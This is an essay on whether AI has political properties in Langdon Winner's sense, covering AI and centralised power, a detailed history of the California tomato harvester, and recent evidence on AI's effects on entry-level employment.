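Other writers say that AI favours a particular political system, whether or not it is dangerous. At Stanford University in 2018, the investor Peter Thiel said that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist. He meant that AI centralises power, because a large government with a lot of data can learn more about people than they know about themselves. But Thiel also co-founded Palantir, a private company that sells data analysis software to businesses and democratic governments. Size is a real advantage, but his remark doesn't explain why a communist party would benefit from it more than an American company would.

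*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compared Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and their purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then produced more new software for both the government and commercial customers. So autocracy and innovation helped each other, although many people had expected autocracy to hold innovation back. A companion paper on trade by the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import China's surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. The imports may have contributed to that decline, or governments that were already becoming more repressive may have sought out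 the technology. These results concern facial recognition, and chatbots or coding assistants might have quite different effects.

*Artificial Intentions* (Keymolen and van der Haak, 2026) applies Winner to government use of AI. Keymolen and van der Haak argue that AI's need for data, expertise and infrastructure requires a new, "horizontally-orientated" governance structure, which suggests cooperation between organisations more than command from above. AI also attracts partnerships with private companies, which they fear will increase private power in government. This differs from the picture of AI as a bomb, since an agency that buys a model depends on its supplier and may have less control over its own work than before.

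Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits against AI companies, makes the broadest claim. He argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI will erode liberal democracy even if it works exactly as intended. He expects wealth to collect in a few companies, and citizens who lose their economic power to lose political power too. If those companies then supply people's basic needs, they can set the terms. The US constitution's protection of free speech stops the government from denying unemployment benefit to its critics, but it would not stop a company from cutting off its own.

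Butterick calls AI inherently political, but the argument depends on who owns AI. Butterick thinks AI companies would never consent to taxes high enough to share the gains widely, which may be a fair prediction about American politics. But if a tax could prevent the damage, the damage isn't inherent in the technology, and AI is closer to what Winner called a flexible technology. The same applies to the tomato harvester, which Butterick counts as inherently political and Winner does not.

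The claims about AI belong in different parts of Winner's grid, and different evidence would count against each of them:

| Claim | Place in the grid | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training the strongest models takes a command system that can stop it at once | Required, internal | Laboratories that train such models safely without one |
| Safety takes licences for developers and monitoring of users | Required, external | Designs that remove the dangerous ability, or defences that make it harmless |
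| AI is communist (Thiel) | Strongly compatible, external | Private companies that gain as much from AI as central governments do |
| AI helps autocrats stay in power (Beraja and co-authors) | Strongly compatible, external | Democracies that gain as much from AI, or autocracies that it destabilises |
| AI in government takes horizontal governance (Keymolen and van der Haak) | Required, internal | An agency that runs its own model under ordinary line management |
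| AI in government attracts private partners (Keymolen and van der Haak) | Strongly compatible, internal | Governments that mostly build and run their own AI |
| AI undermines liberal democracy by concentrating wealth (Butterick) | Strongly compatible, external | Taxes or public ownership that spread the gains |

The claim about laboratories has the best support among the "required" rows because it is based on an actual failure of containment. The claim about licences and monitoring depends on how dangerous the models are, how quickly the danger spreads and how well defences work, all of which are uncertain. AI also doesn't favour only centralised or only decentralised power, because the same model could help a ministry watch its citizens and help a small group of campaigners do work that used to take a large organisation.

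### Who is asking for control?

When a company or an official says that AI requires tight control, the technology may really need it, or the speaker may benefit from it. One way to tell is to check whether the control works against the interests of whoever imposes it. OpenAI's pause held up its most valuable work for eleven days, so it is fairly good evidence that the company saw a real danger. Keeping the weights closed is weaker evidence, because a company that sells access to a model would want to do that even if the model were harmless.

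If the technology alone determined whether developers release their model weights, those with equally capable models would mostly make the same choice. Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs private. Business strategies and governments explain much of this difference, although the strongest American models are also more capable, which gives more reason for caution.

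Governments also add to the pressure for centralised control. French officials chose how far to take vetting and record-keeping, and nothing about a reactor determines whether the gendarmerie should keep a protester's name for one year or five.

*The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency* warns that what officials do in an emergency can become a precedent for how they behave later, especially if courts approve it. This is a good reason to settle the rules for AI before an emergency. Ayres wanted Congress to decide whether wiretapping was necessary, and who would supervise it, before encouraging recycling. A legislature could do the same for AI now by specifying which conversations a company may screen, how long it may keep them, when the police may see them, and who can order a company to withdraw a model. It could also give the emergency powers an expiry date.

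## What did the tomato harvester do to farm work and farm ownership?

People who compare AI to a weapon mostly fear theft, accidents and attacks, while those who compare it to a labour-saving machine worry about what happens when it works as intended. Winner's main example of a labour-saving machine is the mechanical tomato harvester, which spread across California in the second half of the 1960s. He used it to argue that a technology can favour some people over others without anyone planning it, citing figures on lost jobs and the fall in the number of growers.

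### A machine and a tomato to suit it

Growers of canning tomatoes, the kind used in ketchup, soup and paste, once needed large crews for a short harvest. Pickers went through each field three to six times as the fruit ripened. Harvesting a ton of tomatoes took 5.3 hours of labour in the 1950s, according to the agricultural economics magazine Choices (2012).

In the 1940s, Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, began developing a tomato that machines could harvest. In 1949 he took his work to the university's agricultural engineers, including Coby Lorenzen. They designed a harvester but concluded that the plant had to change much more, so Hanna kept breeding for another ten years. The harvester cut the whole plant, shook off the fruit and carried it along belts, where workers riding on the machine removed bad tomatoes and clods of earth. It could harvest a field only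 once, so the tomatoes had to ripen together. They also had to come off the vine easily and have skin tough enough to survive the shaking.

Most growers ignored the harvester for years. Under the Bracero programme, a set of agreements between the United States and Mexico that ran from 1942 to 1964, Mexican men called braceros came to work on American farms for a few weeks or months at a time. *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (Runsten and LeVeen, 1981) reports that braceros gave tomato growers a ready supply of labour at a constant wage throughout the 1950s.

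When the programme ended, growers adopted the machine quickly. About 60 harvesters picked 1 per cent of the crop in 1963, and by 1968 more than 1,450 picked 95 per cent, according to de la Peña (2013). Growers bought the machine before Hanna's tomato was ready. Average yields fell from 21 tons an acre in 1964 to 17 in 1967, and breeders didn't solve the problems with toughness and ripening until after 1970.

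### Checking Winner's numbers

Winner wrote that the harvesters cost more than $50,000 each and saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. He relied on *Tomato technology* (Friedland and Barton, 1976), which summarised their research at the university's Davis campus.

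Runsten and LeVeen cite California studies that put the harvester's savings at $5.41 to $7.47 a ton, after allowing for the price of the machine and 6 per cent interest. The savings depended on the size of the farm, because the first harvesters could cover about 100 acres (40 hectares) in a season. Suppose a grower spreads the price of a $50,000 machine over five seasons and harvests 20 tons an acre. On 100 acres the machine costs $5 a ton, before interest. On 36 acres, the average if 4,000 growers shared the state's 1964 acreage, it costs about $14, and the extra $9 is more than the whole saving. Small growers could still lease a harvester, and some canning companies bought machines to lease to their growers. Other companies looked for new, larger growers who would buy their own.

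The figure of 32,000 jobs is the difference between the 50,000 harvest workers Friedland and Barton counted in 1964 and the 18,000 they counted in 1972. By 1976 the number had risen to 27,000 because growers had planted more tomatoes, according to *The Farm Workers' Next Battle*, an article in The Nation that argues the farm workers' case. These counts are rough. Runsten and LeVeen reprint other figures that show slightly fewer worker-weeks of harvest work in 1976 than in 1972, which is hard to reconcile with a 50% increase in workers.

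The jobs were also short. Dividing the worker-weeks by the number of workers gives seven or eight weeks each in 1964, so the work lost by 1972 was equal to about 3,400 year-round jobs. The loss still mattered because migrant families put together a year's income from successive harvests, and losing one could make the rest of the route not worth travelling. When machines took over the cotton harvest, fewer pickers came early for the grapes.

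Winner's count of 4,000 growers is the least certain. Runsten and LeVeen's table shows only 1,072 tomato growers in 1964 and has no note on whether that was all of them. If the growers in each size band farmed close to the band's midpoint, those 1,072 had about 115,000 of the state's 143,000 acres of canning tomatoes. Another 2,900 growers would then have averaged about ten acres each. The total also varied from year to year because many growers did not plant tomatoes every year. Winner's count may therefore be right, but it would include many people who grew tomatoes as a sideline.

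Growers who stopped growing tomatoes also did not necessarily lose their farms. A grower who gave up ten acres of tomatoes could plant something else, and nobody has shown how many lost their land, though a retelling by the food writer Ildi Carlisle-Cummins has 4,428 of 5,000 growers going "out of business" within five years. Tomato growing clearly did become more concentrated. On either count, the average grower had well over twice as many acres of tomatoes in 1973 as in 1964.

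The harvester was only part of the reason. California already had unusually large farms, and in 1900 half its cropland was on holdings of at least 1,000 acres (400 hectares). The tomato industry moved south from the Sacramento area to the flat land around Fresno, where large farms had recently obtained heavily subsidised irrigation water. Cheap water would have favoured those farms even without the harvester.

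### A stacked deck

Winner blamed a process in which science, invention and corporate profit had reinforced one another for decades, rather than a plot. That process favoured some groups over others long before the harvester appeared, and people who objected to the result looked like enemies of progress.

The history supports Winner at several points. University engineers made canning tomatoes a high priority for mechanization after labour shortages and strikes during the Second World War. The growers' association gave Hanna small grants, including $1,000 in 1956, and paid for a "crash program" in 1959. From then until 1964, the university's researchers, the machinery companies and a small group of the larger growers tested and redesigned the machine. The canning companies bought almost the whole crop under contracts that specified the seed, so growers needed the canners' consent to switch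 to the new tomato. Small growers and pickers had no part in any of these stages, and their exclusion did not require anyone to be hostile to them.

Runsten and LeVeen put more weight on intention, seeing the harvester as a way for growers to regain control over workers who had begun to organise. Strikes reached the tomato fields in 1960 and 1961, and in 1965 a university study recommended replacing male pickers with women. The strikes and the study are good evidence of why growers bought the machine, but Hanna had been breeding his tomato since the 1940s. So the machine was not a weapon against a particular union, as McCormick's moulding machines seem to have been, even if some growers were glad to use it as one.

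The idea of a stacked deck is also hard to disprove, because every research programme helps some people more than others. The idea would be stronger with evidence that researchers had turned down, or never considered, a smaller harvester or one that neighbours could share.

### Workers the government had already barred

In the programme's last years, braceros made up 80 to 90 per cent of the workers at the peak of the tomato harvest, or about 40,000 to 45,000 of the 50,000 counted by Friedland and Barton. Congress let the programme lapse at the end of 1964, when machines still picked less than 4 per cent of the crop. On these figures, the machine can't have taken most of the 32,000 jobs from the people who had been doing them, because the government had already sent the braceros home. The number of harvest workers who weren't braceros rose from at most 10,000 in 1964 to 18,000 in 1972.

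So it is better to ask what would have happened to wages and jobs without the machine. The government ended the programme largely to help American farmworkers, expecting that fewer workers would mean higher pay. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested this with records from 46 states. They compared how farm wages changed after 1964 in states that had relied heavily on Mexican workers in 1955 and in states that had used few or none.

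According to the 2017 draft by Clemens and colleagues, wages in a state where braceros had made up 30 per cent of seasonal workers should have risen by about 12 per cent if farmers had changed nothing else, or by about 3 per cent if they had only bought more equipment of the old kind. The researchers could rule out both. Their best estimate was a fall of about 2.5 per cent, which they couldn't distinguish from no change. The number of American seasonal workers didn't rise either.

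Farmers seem to have adjusted to the loss of bracero workers by changing their methods or growing less. Mechanisation of the tomato harvest jumped in California but not in Ohio, which had no braceros by then. In the states that had depended on braceros, production fell for five of six crops without a comparable machine, including most of the vegetables sold fresh. The Ohio comparison is weaker evidence than the fall in production, because Ohio's farms, weather and tomato varieties made the machine less suitable there.

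Runsten and LeVeen reprint figures for California's tomato harvest that fit the same explanation. The wage columns are indexed to 1960 (1960 = 100) and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Share picked by machine | Harvest work (thousand worker-weeks) | Tomato harvest wage, California | Farm wage, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 3.5% | 379 | 104 | 113 |
| 1965 | 20% | 267 | 131 | 118 |
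| 1966 | 70% | 289 | 138 | 126 |
| 1968 | 92% | 293 | 155 | 150 |
| 1970 | 100% | 155 | 169 | 179 |
| 1972 | 100% | 207 | 178 | 197 |
| 1975 | 100% | 253 | 270 | 267 |

Tomato wages rose by 26 per cent in the first harvest without the programme, while farm wages in the country as a whole rose by 4 per cent. By 1970, when every field was mechanised, tomato workers had lost this advantage, partly because sorters on the machine earned less than the pickers they replaced. American farmworkers therefore lost a recent raise, which is a real loss but different from losing a job they already had.

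Mechanisation might also have led Congress to end the programme, by making it unnecessary. Runsten and LeVeen think this happened in part, since Texas growers no longer needed braceros once machines picked their cotton, which left California to defend the programme almost alone. Clemens and colleagues reply that the states that used the most braceros still supported the programme at the end, and that the votes it lost in 1963 came from states that didn't rely on it. Both could be right about different years. Neither account makes the tomato harvester a cause of the programme's end.

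The end of the programme did not force every grower to mechanise, either. Lettuce and lemon growers reorganised the work so that a smaller, steadier workforce could earn more, strawberry growers turned to sharecropping, and white asparagus disappeared from California. Tomato growers had fewer options, because they needed far more people for a short season and hired them through contractors or temporary associations. Without the machine, some of their industry might have moved to Mexico, where canning companies had already set up. In that case the machine may have hurt Mexican workers most, because they lost jobs that would have moved to Mexico after they returned home.

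### Women on the belt, then electric eyes

The harvester also changed the work. Hand pickers had been men who stooped in the sun for piece rates. About 80 per cent of the new workforce were women, who stood on the machine and sorted tomatoes for an hourly wage, keeping up with a moving belt. While growers were using both methods, sorters earned about 20 per cent less than pickers, and about half as much as cannery workers who did the same sorting under a union contract.

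A smaller number of workers got better jobs as drivers and mechanics, and the growing industry needed more people in canneries and transport. Runsten and LeVeen cite one estimate that these new jobs roughly equalled the lost ones in number, but they doubt that many former pickers got them. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* still calls the net effect on farm labour unknown.

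In 1974, strikes at the height of the season won some tomato workers a raise of 50 cents an hour, and a year later California gave farmworkers the legal right to unionise. Growers then began to buy electronic sorters, which use an electric eye to pick out bad fruit. These machines handled 19 per cent of the crop in 1976, 35 per cent in 1977 and nearly all of it by 1981.

Runsten and LeVeen cite an estimate that a new attachment to the harvester eliminated 12,000 to 14,000 jobs, about half of those that remained. If that estimate is right, Winner's figure of 32,000 jobs lost was too high for 1976 but slightly too low a few years later. The first machine had shifted harvest work from men to women, and the attachment then eliminated many of the women's jobs. Because the two models affected workers differently, a judgment about the harvester's politics should specify which model it concerns.

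### Could the winners have paid the losers?

Economists often judge a change by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, applied this test to the harvester. They estimated that society earned a gross return of about 1,000 per cent on the public and private money spent developing it, and that the return would still have been highly favourable if displaced workers had been compensated for their lost wages. The workers received no compensation, and because they had no organisation, nobody demanded it for them.

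A rough calculation makes the result believable. At $5.41 to $7.47 a ton, the savings on the 1970 crop were $18 million to $25 million. Shared among 32,000 workers, that is $570 to $780 each, or $75 to $100 for each week of work they had lost. Most farmworkers probably earned no more than that in a week.

Collecting the money would have been harder, since growers did not keep all of the gain. The price they received, adjusted for inflation, fell by about a fifth between 1964 and 1970, so some of the benefit went to the canning companies and perhaps to shoppers. The state could have taxed the canneries, or the university could have charged a fee on each machine and paid it into a fund for workers. The result of the test also depends on who counts as a loser. If the government had already barred the braceros, an economist could leave their lost wages out of the calculation, and the machine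 would look even better. Schmitz and Seckler concluded that the country needed policies to share the costs and benefits of new technology more fairly.

### The lawsuit

In 1979 lawyers from California Rural Legal Assistance, which represents the rural poor, sued the university on behalf of the California Agrarian Action Project and a group of farmworkers. They alleged that the university's mechanisation research used public money to help large agricultural businesses at the expense of workers, small farmers and consumers. Winner mentioned the case in his essay while it was still in the courts.

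Most of the claims did not reach trial. The surviving argument concerned the Hatch Act of 1887, under which the federal government pays for agricultural research in the states. In 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh ordered the university to set up a process to ensure that it considered the intended beneficiaries, small family farmers first, when spending this money. In the Los Angeles Times article *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*, the university's lawyer objected that such interference would make research political. *Setback for Research*, an editorial in the same newspaper, sympathised with the plaintiffs but noted that they had never proved a conflict of interest or a bias towards big farms.

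The California Court of Appeal reversed the order in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (1989). The Hatch Act does not contain the words "small family farmer", and Congress had passed separate laws to help small farms. The trial court had also never found that research under the act had harmed anyone. The appeal judges wrote that "the judiciary is not the forum to debate national farm policy". The order might not have changed much anyway, since federal money made up only 3 per cent of the research station's budget.

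The case shows how hard it is to sue over research that favours some people over others. A judge can punish a conspiracy or enforce a duty that a law spells out, but the plaintiffs were mostly complaining about whose problems the researchers had chosen to solve. Politicians had more power over that. While the suit was under way, the US Secretary of Agriculture cancelled federal funding for research on labour-saving machines in California. The harvester also prompted a countermovement of small growers and supporters of local food, according to *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), a history of the machine by The Henry Ford, an American museum.

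### Who programs the machine?

The harvester replaced pickers, and its belt then set the pace for the remaining workers. Another machine might save as much labour and let workers set the pace. The historian David Noble made this point about machine tools, which cut metal parts, by comparing record/playback with numerical control. With either method, nobody had to guide the tool for each additional part. Record/playback copied a machinist's own movements, while numerical control let managers move the work of directing the tool to an office.

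In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble explained why numerical control won out over record/playback, a system General Electric had developed in the late 1940s. The US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later bought the machines for its aircraft contractors. Managers also liked the idea of depending less on skilled machinists, but many were disappointed because the machines went wrong so often that experienced people still had to watch them. As with the harvester, public money had supported one design well before most buyers made a choice.

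The main weakness in Noble's account is that it compares two methods that were not equally capable. Record/playback could only repeat what a machinist had already done by hand, and the Air Force wanted complicated curved parts that were extremely hard to make by hand. The Air Force therefore had a technical reason to prefer numerical control, whatever managers thought of machinists. The comparison works best for ordinary parts, which either method could produce.

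Numerical control also left open who would write the programs. From the 1970s, manufacturers put small computers on the machines so that a machinist could write or correct a program on the shop floor. Many West German firms gave machinists this job, while many American firms kept it in the office.

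## Is AI a labour-saving machine of the same kind?

The tomato harvester did one job on one crop for a few weeks a year. A language model can draft a contract, write a program or answer a customer's complaint, so AI could affect many more kinds of worker. Workers can also use AI themselves, whereas no tomato picker could afford a $50,000 harvester. Economists can apply the same general method to both machines to work out how they change the demand for workers.

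### Tasks, prices and hours

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that a firm can give to people or to machines. A new machine takes over some tasks, which reduces the demand for labour. It also lowers costs, so firms sell more and need more people for the tasks that remain. And it may create new tasks that people do better than machines, which they call the reinstatement effect. The tomato harvester had all three effects. It replaced the pickers, growers planted more tomatoes, and people found work sorting fruit on the machine.

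These effects don't have to balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

Suppose that a product takes 100 hours of labour and nothing else, and that each hour costs 1. AI then takes over 40 of the hours at 30 per cent of what the labour cost. The firm pays 60 for people and 12 for AI, so the unit cost falls from 100 to 72. If the price falls with the cost, customers buy more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. For every 100 hours of labour the firm used before, it now uses

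60 × (100/72)^e

If e is 0.5, the answer is about 71 hours, so the firm needs fewer people. If e is 2, it is about 116, so the firm needs more people although AI does 40 per cent of the old work. The break-even point is an e of about 1.56. Changing the numbers shows what else matters:

| What AI takes over | New unit cost | Hours if e = 0.5 | Hours if e = 2 | Break-even e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, at 30% of the labour cost | 72 | 71 | 116 | 1.56 |
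| 40 hours, at 90% of the labour cost | 96 | 61 | 65 | 12.5 |
| 90 hours, at 30% of the labour cost | 37 | 16 | 73 | 2.32 |

A mediocre machine can be worse for workers than a very good one, because it replaces them without making the product much cheaper. But if AI takes over nearly every task, demand has to respond much more strongly to lower prices for people to stay employed, and if it takes over every task, no increase in demand will help.

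The example assumes that the firm passes the saving on to customers. A firm with little competition could leave the price at 100 and take the saving as profit, and it would then need only 60 hours. The example also holds wages fixed and leaves out both new tasks and the other products customers might buy with the money they save. Even when hours rise to 116, labour's share of the cost falls from 100 to 83 per cent, and the rest goes to whoever supplies the AI. Finally, the example counts total hours, not who works them, and extra work for experienced staff doesn't help a trainee whose tasks were among the 40 hours.

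### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed evidence about such trainees comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The shortfall had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

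Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Workers in exposed jobs became less likely to quit or lose them. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. Young workers in the two exposed groups made up less than 6 per cent of the sample, so their shortfall amounts to only about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. A large loss for one group can therefore have little effect on the national total.

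Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude. It did not fall in the same way where users mostly work on tasks with Claude, and older workers in those occupations did slightly better. This is roughly what the task model predicts, although the data cover only one AI company's customers.

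Official records show a similar fall. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau compared industries within each state and found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI* (October 2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, and that firms were also ending fewer contracts.

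The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American organisations that study jobs, give a much bigger number. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But the 1.5 million estimate depends on how far the old trend would have continued, and the researchers say high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

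### How much of this is AI?

Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot, which is a problem for the simplest explanation. Employers may have hired less because they expected AI to improve, but interest rates were also rising and technology companies were cutting back after the pandemic. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment.

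The results also depend on whether education is taken into account. In the firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could follow from 2018, employment of young people grew by about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The gap halved to 9 points when they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, but AI is also good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect.

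Remote work is the main rival explanation. Tedeschi (2026), in *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, argues that new recruits learn less when their colleagues are at home, so employers prefer experienced people for remote jobs. Tedeschi also notes that employment rates since 2019 have fallen slightly more among young people without degrees than among young graduates, even though those without degrees are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. In the payroll data, however, allowing for remote work reduced the gap between the most and least exposed occupations only from 18 points to 15.

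Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026, when they expected any effect of AI to be easiest to see. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change this finding.

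Fairlie and Wu's result is less reassuring than it looks, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café still counts as employed. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) grouped graduates by subject. Tedeschi reports its main result, which is that after late 2022 initial employment fell by about 5 percentage points, and initial earnings by about 13 per cent, for graduates in the tenth of subjects most exposed to AI, compared with those in less exposed ones. AI may therefore be affecting which jobs young people get more than whether they get one.

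Another test is whether the firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, such as accounting, software development and teaching, at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT. They found effects on earnings and hours close to zero, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but not by more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI.

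This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the records stop in December 2024 and AI has become far more capable since. Comparing firms also misses some effects. A firm that doesn't use AI may stop hiring because it expects to use it soon, or because it has lost customers to a competitor that does.

AI probably explains part of the fall in entry-level hiring. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how large that part is.

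### The students who changed their minds

American students are already acting on the expectation that AI will take jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026 and by 18 per cent over two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Graduate enrolment fell by 27 per cent over the same two years. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students were choosing other subjects rather than skipping college.

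That doesn't prove AI has destroyed programming jobs. Students also left computer science after the internet crash of 2000, when AI wasn't writing code. Graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, so visas also affect their enrolment. A Goldman Sachs analyst, quoted by Fortune (2026) in June, noted that students had changed subjects in response to the job market before, but thought they might be moving faster this time because AI is so prominent. If many students leave because of a forecast and it proves wrong, programmers could become scarce in a few years.

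### The case for broad gains

So far, the evidence on total employment favours the economists who expect most workers to benefit. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Nothing close to that has happened yet. Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, explains why with the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. If AI makes legal advice or software cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that lawyers and programmers stay busy. This corresponds to the case in the worked example where e is above 1.56.

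There is also some evidence that AI creates new tasks. In the Danish survey, about 17 per cent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI said it had given them entirely new tasks, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and those who changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. People who move easily into new occupations may have done well anyway, but the result fits the idea that a chatbot can supply expertise that a newcomer lacks.

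The difficulty is the speed of AI's development. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that markets need time to create new demand and workers need time to change jobs, while Amodei says AI is moving faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. McCrory himself accepts that hiring has weakened for young people in jobs exposed to AI.

A second difficulty is that AI may soon be able to do the new tasks as well as the old ones. A harvester that replaced a tomato picker could not also do his next job in a cannery, but the same AI model might do both. The history of earlier machines is therefore a weaker guide if AI becomes able to do most tasks at low cost. In the worked example, with an elasticity of 2, AI creates jobs when it does 40 of the 100 hours but destroys more than a quarter of the work when it does 90.

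### Who owns the machine?

McCormick owned his moulding machines, and growers or canning companies owned the harvesters. Most employers only rent AI, and their staff can rent it too. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 40 per cent of workers had used a chatbot at work even where their employer neither encouraged it nor provided one. A worker who uses their own chatbot and finishes early gains some control over the working day, which no machine in Winner's examples gave ordinary workers.

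That control seems to have brought workers little extra pay. In Denmark, 85 per cent of chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks, and their pay did not rise. An employer can also ban the private tool or raise targets once everyone works faster.

The harvester favoured large farms because it was worth its price only on about 100 acres or more. AI has no such minimum. A two-person accounting firm can buy a subscription for each employee and stop paying when business is slow. Training people and connecting the model to the firm's records cost more than the subscriptions. The Danish benefits were greatest at workplaces that encouraged use, had their own chatbot and provided training, and large firms can usually afford more of that.

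The evidence on whether AI favours large firms is mixed. Bonney and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, used a US Census Bureau survey and found that large firms used AI more, but that use did not rise steadily with size. Babina and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, found that American firms that invested in AI during the 2010s grew faster, and that this growth was concentrated among firms that were already large. But those firms had to hire specialists to build their own systems, whereas a small business can now rent a much better one, so this result may overstate the advantage of size among AI's users. Size is clearly an advantage among AI's suppliers, since only a few companies can pay to train the strongest models, and AI's equivalent of the large tomato grower, if it has one, may be the company that sells the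 model.

### The belt and the electric eye

The harvester's belt set the pace for the people who sorted tomatoes on it. A chatbot doesn't drive work in that way, because it responds only when prompted, but other software does. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms for the OECD about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. About 90 per cent of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 per cent in four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. Many of these tools are simple, such as a program that records working hours, but AI makes it easier to analyse every call or email. The gap between Japan and the United States suggests that employers have a choice, since both countries can buy the same software.

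AI agents could bring back work like sorting on the harvester's belt. Someone who used to write reports may instead check reports that several agents produce faster than anyone can read them. Growers eventually automated most of the sorting with an electric eye. Checking AI's work is one of the new tasks that Danish workers reported, and it could also be automated as models get better at checking one another.

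AI can also spread skill or erode it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers who received suggested replies from an AI system. On average, the workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. New and less skilled workers improved most, while the best gained little. The system had learned partly from the best workers' conversations, much as record/playback copied a skilled machinist's movements. The company could then give their methods to everyone else, which helps newcomers but makes experts easier to replace.

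People may also lose skills they stop practising. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the system was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. Still, a hospital that depends on AI may have trouble when the system fails, and its doctors may be in a weaker position to object to how managers use the technology.

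### Can developers build a machine that helps workers?

Noble's history of machine tools showed that similar equipment could leave control with machinists or move it to an office. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar argument about AI. They think companies build too little AI that works alongside people, because developers' and employers' incentives favour automation, early choices are hard to reverse, and much of the industry believes in automating. Their nine proposals include changing the tax code, enforcing competition law and giving workers legal rights over their expertise.

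Acemoglu and colleagues define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. The economist Joshua Gans objects that he doesn't know what this means and doubts that anyone does. He has a point, because the customer-support system made beginners' labour more valuable but probably made experts' rare skills less valuable, and the definition doesn't settle whose skills should count. A regulator who had to approve "pro-worker" software would regularly have to decide that.

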